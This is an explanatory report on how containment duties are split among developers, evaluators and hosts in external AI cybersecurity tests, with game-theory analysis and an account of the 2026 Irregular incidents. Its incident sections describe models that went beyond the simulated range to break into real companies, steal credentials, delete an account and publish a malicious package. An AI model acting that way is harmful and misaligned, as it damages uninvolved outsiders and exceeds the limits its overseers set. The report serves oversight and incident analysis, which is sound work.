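# Who is responsible for containment when AI systems are tested and deployed across several organisations

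## The parties, the boundary and the words for responsibility

Containment means keeping an AI system's actions inside the machines, networks and permissions intended for it. Engineers do this with many separate controls, such as a firewall rule, an account with narrow rights or a person watching a log. Together these form the boundary between what the system may and may not reach. If one company trains a model, runs it on its own computers and tests it with its own staff, that company manages the entire boundary. But advanced models seldom stay within one company for long. Outside specialists test them before release, cloud companies rent out the machines they run on, and other businesses build products on them, so each of these organisations manages part of the boundary.

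Someone then has to make each piece work and check that it does, and someone bears the consequences if it fails. These may be different organisations. The question of who is responsible became urgent in July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under cybersecurity testing had acted on real systems belonging to people who had no part in the tests.

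### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the model and grants access to it, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. An evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a young field of such organisations. The field includes Apollo Research, which looks for models covertly pursuing their own goals, METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can do, and Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity. Governments also test models, and AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025.

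Developers use evaluators to confirm their own results, try independent methods and add capacity. In Europe, they also face regulatory pressure. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access" to their models, including, where appropriate, versions without the usual safeguards. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient access" means.

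The host is the cloud provider whose computers and network run the model or the test. One test can involve two hosts, one for the model and another for the simulated targets, and an evaluator with its own machines may not need a host on its side. A customer uses the model or a product built on it. An outside party, such as a shop whose website a model attacks by mistake, has not agreed to anything but can be harmed if the boundary fails. An organisational interface exists wherever one organisation's controls depend on what another does or says it does.

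### An external test from start to finish

The developer and the evaluator first agree on the terms of access in a contract or a memorandum of understanding. The model usually stays with the developer, and the evaluator exchanges text with it through an application programming interface (API), using a secret key that identifies the evaluator. For a hacking test, the developer or a trusted evaluator also switches off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking-related inputs or outputs. AISI, for example, can switch them off itself, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

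The evaluator builds something for the model to attack, often a simulated network called a cyber range. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. The model must survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract data from a production database and try to avoid detection. Irregular's engineers choose the fictional company's name and normally check it against real companies and websites. The model's instructions included that name and the target's addresses on the simulated network. Developers may also help write the instructions, since Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to the prompt for tests in Irregular's environment as Anthropic's own.

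The simulated targets and the model's tools sit in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on machines that a host supplies or the evaluator owns. A program called a harness connects the model to the sandbox. It sends the model the task, and the model returns a command. The harness runs the command on a machine in the sandbox and sends back the output, and this cycle can repeat for hundreds of turns. The developer's side therefore produces the commands and the evaluator's side carries them out, and neither sees everything the other sees.

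Irregular says a typical job involves at least thousands of simulations on the model intended for release and at least one baseline model, with a turnaround of roughly 48 to 72 hours. No team of people could read that much in real time. The evaluator reviews the results afterwards, and the developer uses them to decide what safeguards the released model needs.

### Capture-the-flag exercises, and why the safeguards come off

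Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also train on. The evaluator hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine in the network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The format leaves the method open, which helps evaluators find out what a model can do but makes containment harder, because the model has a reason to try any route that might lead to the flag. If the intended target is offline, agents often look for another way in.

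Early exercises were fairly self-contained. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Models have since become too good for many such sets. In response, Irregular created *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark that uses real mobile devices, databases and hosted services, with their defences left in place and no planted weaknesses. Internet access also makes tests more realistic. Real attackers look things up and download tools, so a test without a connection may understate what a criminal could do with the model. But when a simulation closely resembles a real company, a model can't easily tell from appearances that it has left the exercise and reached a real one.

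Switching off the cyber classifiers lets a developer measure what the model can do without them. With these filters on, a low score might only show that the filters work, and the developer would learn little about what happens if somebody gets round them. The model usually keeps its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, although developers sometimes test "helpful-only" versions that lack it. Anthropic accepts that testing without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

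The developer runs the classifier on the model's inputs and outputs, which works wherever the model's commands are executed. Once the classifier is off, much of the remaining protection comes from the sandbox and its network, which the evaluator and the host usually control in an external test.

### The controls, and who can reach them

The table lists the main controls in such a test and the parties that can operate each one directly. Arrangements vary. For example, an evaluator that owns its machines also has the host's powers.

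| Control | What it does | Who can operate it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Network egress (traffic leaving the sandbox, including any path to the internet) | Limits which systems the model's commands can reach | Evaluator, in the sandbox's settings; host, on the network underneath |
| Keys to the model | Allow a test to send requests to the model | Developer issues and revokes them; evaluator stores them |
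| Accounts and passwords inside the test | Give the model rights on particular machines | Evaluator |
| Cyber classifiers | Block hacking-related inputs and outputs | Developer; evaluator, if it holds the switch |
| Scope in the prompt (the targets and actions that the test permits) | Instructs the model where to stop | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Monitoring | Shows what the model is doing | Developer, for the model's text; evaluator, for text and traffic; host, for traffic |
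| Power to stop | Ends a run | Developer, by cutting off the API; evaluator, by ending the run; host, by shutting down machines |

The developer is least able to check egress. It may read in a transcript that a download succeeded, but it can't see the firewall rule that allowed it, and before the first run there is no transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since the summer the company has asked evaluators to give the sandbox no connection by default except to the model's API, keep the keys outside it, and have someone verify this configuration before every evaluation. The evaluator can do this check at the developer's request.

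Stating the scope in the prompt is a different kind of control because it works only if the model complies. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Wording still matters, and Anthropic now wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a model that believes the false claim may conclude that any website it reaches must be part of the simulation.

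Monitoring also depends on scope. A host that sees a rented machine contacting a shop's website has no particular reason to object, since rented machines do that routinely. Ordinary security software, by contrast, flags most of what the model is supposed to do in a hacking test, according to Irregular. Picking out the forbidden action requires knowing which targets the test permits, and the people who designed the exercise have that information.

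The three off-switches stop different things. If the developer cuts off the API, the model can issue no further commands, but a program it has already started in the sandbox may keep running. Shutting down the machines ends that program but doesn't remove a file the model has already published elsewhere. The Australian guidance asks organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar American guidance on hardening sandboxes for model tests, led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency. This guidance is voluntary and is the most detailed the federal government has issued.

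### Five relations to a control

To say that an organisation "is responsible for" the firewall can mean at least five things.

- It is *able to operate* the control if it can change the setting itself, without asking anyone.
- It is *assigned to operate* the control if an agreement or a procedure gives it that job.
- It is *answerable* for the control if it has to explain a failure and see that somebody puts it right.
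- It is *informed* of the control's state if it receives current evidence of whether the control is working.
- It is *liable* if, under the law or a contract, it has to pay for the harm when the control fails.

In a small organisation, one person may stand in all five relations without noticing that they differ. When several organisations are involved, a different party can stand in each. In an invented example, a bank commissions a test to find out whether an unreleased model could help an intruder. The control is the rule that blocks all outbound traffic from the sandbox except to the model's API.

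The host manages the firewall, and only its staff can edit the rule, so only the host can operate the control. The test plan gives the evaluator the job of keeping the sandbox offline, which it does by filing a request with the host. The developer has promised a regulator that nobody will test its model on an open network, and must answer for any breach. A monitoring firm receives the traffic records. The bank rented the machines in its own name and accepted terms that make it pay for damage done from its account.

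One weekend an engineer at the host restores an old firewall template, which removes the rule that sealed the sandbox. The monitoring firm's records show internet traffic from Saturday on, but its report to the bank is not due until Friday, and nobody has told the firm that the sandbox should be sealed. The evaluator is relying on a closed ticket from the host, and the developer is relying on the evaluator's word. On Sunday the model breaks into the website of a real shop whose name resembles the fictional target's. The evaluator had agreed to keep the sandbox sealed but had no access to the rule, and the host had never agreed to do so. The bank bears the consequences, although it could neither see nor change the rule.

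The bank's test had no control owner, meaning one party named as answerable for the control working, with the power to operate and check it. The evaluator could have filled the role if the host had let it set the rule, if it had tried the connection itself before each run, and if the developer had named it as answerable for the result. The control would still have had an owner if the bank had kept the liability, although a party that pays nothing when a control fails has less reason to check it carefully.

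Published guidance often covers only some of these relations. The Australian government's *Guidance for AI adoption* tells organisations to "assign, document and clearly communicate who is accountable", including contractors and third-party providers, but naming a party doesn't establish that it has access to the relevant control. Hurel and colleagues give more detail in a table of security measures for evaluator access. The table assigns every technical measure to the developer, marks every contractual one as joint, and assigns none to the evaluator alone. Relying on the developer makes sense for the dangers they mainly consider, such as model theft or leaked credentials. It works less well for an evaluator's own network, where the developer usually can't access the settings. A "joint" duty to maintain a security standard also doesn't specify which of the two should check the connection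 on the morning of the test.

### Three kinds of boundary failure

A model under test can end up acting on a real system in three quite different ways.

In a sandbox escape, the model exploits a flaw to reach systems that the sandbox should block. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case from an internal test in which its models had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. In a misconfiguration, a path that should be closed is open, and the model can use it without an exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI both say this happened in Irregular's environment. In an out-of-scope action on a permitted connection, the evaluator has opened the path on purpose, and the model uses it for something the test does not allow. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some used it against real people and organisations.

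The AISI case shows that a test can let agents reach systems they have no permission to attack. As OpenAI (2026) describes it, the agents were authorised to attack only the simulated range, but their network connection gave them access to the whole public internet. Nobody had told them explicitly what they were allowed to do on the internet outside the range.

Investigators need to ask different questions about each kind of failure. After an escape, they need to know who chose and maintained the software that failed, and whether there was a second barrier behind it. After a misconfiguration, they need to know who set the control and who should have checked it. When the system used a permitted connection, a firewall check before the run can't catch the problem, because every setting is as intended. Investigators then need to know who approved the connection, who wrote the scope and who was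 watching the run.

Real events don't always fit one category. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, but it did find that models had used several misconfigurations, without compromising outside systems. Whether a model that uses a misconfiguration has done something wrong depends partly on its instructions and what it had inferred about its environment. The parties also have a stake in the label, because "escape" draws attention to the abilities of the developer's model, while "misconfiguration" draws attention to whoever set up the network, which in an external test is often the evaluator.

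## How responsibility diffuses when several parties could check

Several organisations can often check whether a sandbox is sealed. The evaluator can try to reach a website from inside it, the host can read the firewall rules, and the developer can ask either of them for proof. Having several possible checkers sometimes makes a control safer than having one, but each party may also skip the check because it expects another to do it.

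### A definition and three forms

Responsibility for a control diffuses when at least two parties could check the control, or insist that somebody does, but it has no control owner. This can happen in three ways.

In a *gap*, nobody is answerable. For example, the developer assumes the evaluator is responsible for the sandbox's network, the evaluator leaves it on the host's default settings, and no document mentions it. In an *overlap*, two or more parties are answerable and each relies on the other. A contract might require both the developer and the evaluator to keep the test offline. The developer sees the evaluator's signature on the test plan and assumes the evaluator has tested the connection, while the evaluator assumes the same from the developer's approval. In a *mismatch*, one party is answerable but can't change the control or doesn't know what state it is in. In the bank's test,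 the evaluator was answerable but couldn't edit the firewall rule.

Gaps, overlaps and mismatches need different fixes. When there is a gap because no party owns a check, the parties can close it by naming an owner. When there is an overlap because several parties own the same check, they have to choose one owner or give each party a separate check. When there is a mismatch because one party has the duty to check and another has the access, someone has to move either the duty or the access, even if the contract describes both clearly.

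### Ordinary negligence, and machines nobody can predict

A party that owns a control outright and forgets to test it has been negligent. One way to tell negligence from diffusion is to ask whether an evaluator that skipped a check would also have skipped it when working alone. If so, the fault is its own, but if it skipped the check because it thought the host had done it, responsibility had diffused. Relying on the host may still have been careless, and whether a court would accept it as an excuse is a separate question.

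Accidents often involve both unclear responsibility and people who could have acted but didn't. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) discusses the 2010 explosion of a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. Three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean, had made mistakes. The workers did not know who was in charge of the rig when it exploded, and several government agencies shared oversight without any having overall authority. But Thompson writes that many individuals had both the authority and the knowledge to change the practices behind the errors, and that pressure to save time and money evidently mattered more to them. A clearer division of duties would not have removed that pressure.

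Diffusion differs from what philosophers of AI call a "responsibility gap". *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and therefore cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society would have to give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility. That problem could arise with one company and one machine, whereas diffusion requires several parties and can affect something as predictable as a firewall rule.

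The two problems overlap in the wording of a test's scope, which restrains a model only if the model complies. Unpredictability is a weak excuse for failures in the other controls, because it is a large part of the reason for having a sandbox. Under Thompson's standard for negligent ignorance, which seems right here, executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Nobody could have predicted which shop's website a model would attack, but evaluators know that agents often try unintended routes.

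### Many hands

Thompson had described the general difficulty decades earlier, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, by asking whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody together.

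People in organisations often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson replies that if this excuses one person, it excuses all the others, and then nobody is responsible. When a check is missed, cause is fairly easy to establish, because any party that had tested the connection would have found the open path, so every party's omission contributed to the harm. Most of the argument will be about ignorance, because each party can say that it reasonably believed another had checked. The strength of that excuse depends on what the party had seen. A record of a failed connection attempt from the same morning is a much better reason for confidence than a signature on last month's test plan.

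Thompson was writing about officials. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computer systems raise their own form of the problem, because groups build them, often with components made elsewhere. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, extend Nissenbaum's argument to chains of separate organisations, each of which keeps control of the component it provides. They argue that typically no one actor controls the whole chain, and they describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which an actor can't see. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those organisations deal with in turn, but may know nothing further. The company that made a model has limited knowledge of where it will be used, and the customer has limited knowledge of how it was made, so in many cases nobody can reliably assess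 the risks of the combination.

An external test involves a shorter chain, and the developer and evaluator have usually agreed terms, but the developer may still be two steps away from the evaluator's host. Cobbe and colleagues also stress that these chains can change from one use to the next, which limits the value of an old inspection. For example, if the evaluator rebuilds a sandbox in April, a developer that inspected the old one in March knows little about the new one.

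Unequal power can also create a mismatch between control and responsibility. Large providers depend little on any single customer, so they can offer standard terms that keep them in control of the service but disclaim responsibility for what happens through it. A small evaluator renting machines on such terms may be responsible for settings it cannot inspect. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how often such mismatches lead to harm.

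### The bystander experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) measured how people behave when others could act instead. The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted their study. Newspapers had reported that 38 neighbours watched and none called the police, an account that later proved inaccurate.

The two psychologists put each student alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually recordings. One recorded speaker, who had mentioned being prone to seizures, seemed to have one and begged for help until the sound cut out about two minutes later. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not hear what the others were doing or discuss the emergency with them. The psychologists varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the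 student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

Of the 13 students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% reported it before the sound cut out. Of the 26 who believed one other person was listening, 62% did, and of the 13 who believed four others were listening, 31% did. The average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds.

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why the presence of other people might have this effect. Onlookers share the responsibility, they would share any blame, and each can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. An engineer who notices odd traffic from a sandbox that three companies are watching could reason in all three ways. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Students in the larger groups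 said that other people's presence hadn't affected them, so a company may not learn much by asking its staff whether they rely on others.

The victim needs only one person to help. Darley and Latané calculated the chance of that as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where n is the number of onlookers and P is the chance that each one acts. With their figures for the end of the seizure, the formula gives 85% for one onlooker, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the extra people almost exactly made up for each individual's hesitation. The main harm was delay. By 45 seconds after the start, the chance that the victim had received help was about 50% with one onlooker and zero with five. Delay also matters in containment, since a model can issue many commands while organisations wait for one another.

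The groups were small, and the difference in response speed between one bystander and two was not statistically significant, which makes the result hard to apply to a developer and a single evaluator. Later laboratory and field experiments have mostly found that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, though the decline isn't always steady. A bigger difficulty is that the students were strangers who couldn't talk to each other, whereas companies can. A seizure heard over an intercom is also hard to miss, while an open network path may give no sign until a model uses it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to an alarm than of whether they carry out a routine check.

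### The volunteer's dilemma

The routine check more closely resembles the game-theory problem described in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985). One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for everyone, but the volunteer has to give something up to do it. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses.

Suppose each of n parties can check a sandbox at cost c. The sandbox has an open path to the internet with probability p. If the path is open and nobody checks, each party loses s through compensation, lost business or damage to its reputation. One check is enough to find the path and close it. The parties decide at the same time, without consulting each other.

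A party that checks always loses c, while a party that skips the check loses s only if the path is open and every other party also skips it. If each party skips with probability q, the other n − 1 parties all skip with probability q^(n−1), so the expected loss from skipping is ps × q^(n−1).

If that loss were greater than c, every party would want to check, and each could then safely leave the job to the others. If it were smaller, nobody would check, and each would have a reason to step in. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all parties behave alike and none can do better by changing its own odds, the two are equal:

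c = ps × q^(n−1), which gives q = (c/(ps))^(1/(n−1))

The probability that nobody checks is q^n, or (c/(ps))^(n/(n−1)).

For example, suppose a check costs £1,000 (c), the chance of an open path is 5% (p), and an incident would cost each party £200,000 (s). Then ps is £10,000 and c/(ps) is 0.1.

| Parties able to check | Chance that a given party skips | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
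| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 46% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

A sole owner always checks, because checking costs £1,000 and not checking leads to an expected loss of £10,000. As the number of parties grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 10%.

The arrangement is also expensive. The four parties carry out just over two checks on average, when one would be enough, and sometimes they carry out none. The cost of the checks plus the expected losses comes to £4,000 for the group, compared with £1,000 for a sole owner. In equilibrium, each party does no better than if it had checked every time.

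The game has other equilibria, in which exactly one party checks. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, notes that players usually can't reach these without coordination, and the 1985 paper found no definitive answer to what a rational player should do unless the players could communicate freely. Naming a control owner is one way to coordinate. Once everyone knows that the evaluator does the check, the others gain nothing by repeating it, and the evaluator knows that nobody else will check if it doesn't.

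People don't follow the equilibrium exactly. Diekmann tested it on students in Mannheim and analysed the choices of the 301 who had understood the game. When volunteering cost half of what was at stake, 39% held back in pairs and 72% in groups of five, compared with predictions of 50% and 84%. If the players' choices are independent, this leaves 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five without a volunteer, compared with predictions of 25% and 42%. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but groups without any volunteer did not become more common, contrary to the theory. These results are therefore weak grounds for concluding that a missed check is more likely with four parties than with three. There is better support for concluding that it is more likely with several parties than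 with a sole owner, who has nobody to wait for.

The calculation also assumes that checking takes every party the same effort, which is seldom true of a sandbox. An evaluator can test its own network with far less effort than the developer. Diekmann's students handled large differences well. In a pair where one player would lose 10 points by volunteering and the other 50, with 100 at stake, the first held back only 5% of the time and the second 81%. The students did worse with small differences in larger groups. A player who would lose 40 points when everyone else would lose 50 held back 33% of the time in a pair and 70% in a group of five. Companies may therefore settle into a sensible arrangement without discussion if one is obviously best placed to check, but relying on this would be unwise when several have similar access.

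The game is played once, but companies that work together repeatedly can learn who is reliable and drop a partner who isn't, which could make the real danger smaller. The game also assumes that players know the odds, and the danger could be larger when they don't. In the Irregular incidents, neither side knew about the internet connection, so both probably thought an open path very unlikely and saw little reason to check.

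### When outside parties bear the loss

In the formula, s covers only the loss to a party to the test. If an incident costs an outside shop £200,000 but each party to the test only £15,000, then ps is £750, less than the £1,000 price of a check, so nobody checks, not even a sole owner. Yet the shop's expected loss is £10,000, ten times the price of the check.

All the parties may fail to check even when ps is greater than c. If their own stakes are low enough that c/(ps) is 0.5, the chance that nobody checks is 25% with two parties, 35% with three and 40% with four.

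Naming an owner is therefore not enough when outsiders would suffer most of the harm, because the owner also needs a reason to check. In this example, a sole owner would check if an incident cost it more than £20,000, so a contract penalty of £6,000 on top of the £15,000 it would already lose would be enough. If four parties split that penalty equally, each would stand to lose £16,500, and none would check. A customer or regulator could also refuse to let the test start without proof of the check, which works even if the owner would lose nothing in an incident.

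The size of s is hard to estimate in practice. A developer whose models are constantly in the news could lose more in reputation than the victim loses in money. A host that rents machines to thousands of customers probably expects to lose very little when one customer runs a careless test.

### When a second checker helps

Real checks sometimes miss open paths, although we have assumed so far that one check finds them all. These misses are the main argument for redundancy, or having more than one check. If a careful checker finds 90% of open paths, one checker misses 10% and two independent checkers together miss only 1%. A second checker is worth having even if both become somewhat less careful, because two still do better than one careful checker as long as each finds more than about 68% of open paths.

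Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against taking such benefits for granted. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities, but Sagan argued that adding them could make the facilities less secure in three ways. The first is a common-mode error, which defeats every layer at once, as when a fire in one engine brings down an aircraft whose other engines still work. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider working for the attackers, and every new recruit might be one. The second is social shirking, a form of the bystander effect in which each guard is less alert because there are others. The third is overcompensation, in which managers feel safer and take on more risk.

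Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance but disputed how much this proves. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of stopping an attack are otherwise independent, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then rises to about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. With a 5% reduction, it rises to almost 100% and stays there for any force of ordinary size.

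No public data showed which curve was right. Bunn also pointed out that adding guards can improve each guard's performance. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. A larger force can also apply a two-person rule, so that no insider is ever alone with something critical. Bunn wanted to settle the matter with mock attacks on real facilities. At CISAC's 2017 Stanford event, *Insider Threats*, Sagan recalled that their exchange had made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

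Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system backfire. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, although it made common-mode error worse. The shirking result supports redundancy less than it appears to. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55% of normal, however many colleagues the guard has, so a large enough force always makes up for the shirking.

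The value of a second containment check depends largely on whether it uses different evidence from the first. If the developer and the evaluator both rely on the same incorrect network diagram, the second check adds almost nothing. If the evaluator reads the firewall rules while someone else tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, one of them can catch what the other misses. The checkers also need to work without seeing each other's results, because seeing a colleague's approval tempts them to check less carefully.

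An additional organisation can also bring new risks. It may need accounts and keys, which an intruder could steal. A team that has two sign-offs may also feel safe enough to take more risk, such as running a more realistic attack with the filters off. An outsider who only tries the connection and reports the result needs very little access, so this kind of second check adds little risk.

Thompson reaches a similar conclusion about organisations in general, and admits the irony of solving the problem of too many hands by adding more, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". Thompson prefers overseers who work side by side on different jobs to overseers arranged in layers, because a higher layer tends to repeat the work of the one below and needs oversight itself. In a hacking test, the evaluator could be accountable for the egress rule, while an engineer who had no part in setting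 it up tests the connection before each run. Each would record a result before seeing the other's, and the run would start only after both had done so.

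## The Irregular incidents: an internet connection neither side knew about

During hacking tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations. All three developers were using Irregular as an outside evaluator. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a simulated network with no internet connection, but the network was connected to the internet. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published much more about its own part than the other companies have about theirs.

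### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own tests for anything similar. It started on Thursday 23 July, found signs of internet access the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents, and on Monday it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. When it published its findings on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

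Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its tests. OpenAI made this public on 4 August, and Meta disclosed its own case the next day. These discoveries began because OpenAI reported a different accident, and as far as the published accounts show, no alarm at Irregular or at a developer prompted them.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, its family of models, could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, and in four of them Claude attacked the same company. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling material for METR.

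Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published these results on 9 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* noted that the January incident was not discovered until August.

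### The damage to outsiders

| Model | Date | Effect on outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Gained full control of a machine, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | Reached its limit on processed text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Probably April 2026 | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user records, and deleted an account | Lost access when the company's system stopped responding (in the most aggressive run) |
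| Anthropic's internal research model | Probably June 2026 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script | Recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 18 July 2026 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then entered one firm's database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |
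| OpenAI model | Not published | Exploited a real website, then found and used credentials to operate it | Not published |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Not published | Breached an unnamed company and reportedly changed its internal systems | Not published |

Two of the dates are inferences. The research model's incident is dated to June 2026 because that date appears in the model's reasoning. The Opus 4.7 incident is dated to April by elimination, because Anthropic said in July that the earliest incidents it then knew of were from April.

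Opus 4.7 may have been one of several AI systems that attacked the company. In the company's user database, it found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI systems had left behind. Irregular confirms that different models targeted this domain and that the incident involved several of its customers.

The Mythos 5 case troubles Anthropic most. The model uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic believes the 15 machines that installed it all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

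In this case, outsiders acted before anyone involved in the test. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, confirms the date and now attributes the package to Anthropic's agent. *Edition 14* (2026), a newsletter by the journalist Hakan, uses PyPI's public logs to show that the registry quarantined the package within 18 minutes. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the package and warning others. The package imitated a genuine one that users downloaded about 778,000 times that day, so a slower response could have harmed many more people. But PyPI could see only that the package was malicious, and Anthropic did not begin the search that connected it to a test until five days later.

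### Meta's statement

Meta's public account is short. A spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation" (quoted in Willison, 2026, a link blog). Meta added that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report in The Star, 2026). An Irregular spokesperson said that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape.

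Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported the name of the model and the changes to the victim's systems in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, for the technology publication The Information.

In the sentences that reporters quoted, Meta names Irregular as the source of the error and doesn't mention any check of its own. In a letter on 7 August, the American senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta for much of the missing information, including who at the company could approve a test with reduced safeguards, whether its staff had watched the tests in real time, what standard of isolation applied, and when it first noticed the intrusion (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a reply by 7 September.

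### What the prompt asserted and left out

In all four of its incidents, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. OpenAI's models were told the same. Anthropic was vouching for the isolation of a network that Irregular operated, and no published account describes anyone testing the claim before including it.

None of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic now thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made this clear. Its later experiments give that view some support. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, starting close to harmful actions, and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

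These runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so by the end an instruction in the opening prompt would have been hundreds of turns old. But the replays began when the model was already well into an attack. An instruction at the start might have kept it from beginning one, but the experiment didn't test this.

Either organisation could have made sure the prompt defined the scope. Irregular designed the exercises and knew which machines were part of them, and Anthropic could have refused to run a hacking test whose prompt set no limits. Neither has said whose job it was to define the scope.

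### The open path

Anthropic calls the open connection a "misconfiguration", but also says that internet access was available because of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". These could be quite different failures. If Irregular had agreed to seal the network and an engineer got a setting wrong, Irregular made an ordinary mistake in a task it was responsible for and had the access to do. If the two companies had never agreed on who would seal the network, or had different ideas of what "no internet access" covered, the failure was in the arrangement between them.

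Irregular's account is compatible with either a mistake or a misunderstanding. The company says that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which suggests a mistake, but it also plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, to "prevent future misunderstandings". The statement that neither side knew fits a mistake somewhat better, because engineers who had opened the connection on purpose would have known about it. The contract and the test plan might settle the question, but neither company has published them.

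The models also reached the internet in different ways. The machine that Opus 4.7 used had a direct connection. Mythos 5 found credentials during the exercise that gave it access. The research model went through its target machines, which were online, and the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. An engineer who tried to open a website from the model's own machine would have caught the direct connection but could easily have missed the others. A complete check had to cover every machine and credential in the exercise. Irregular was in the best position to do that, since it had set them up.

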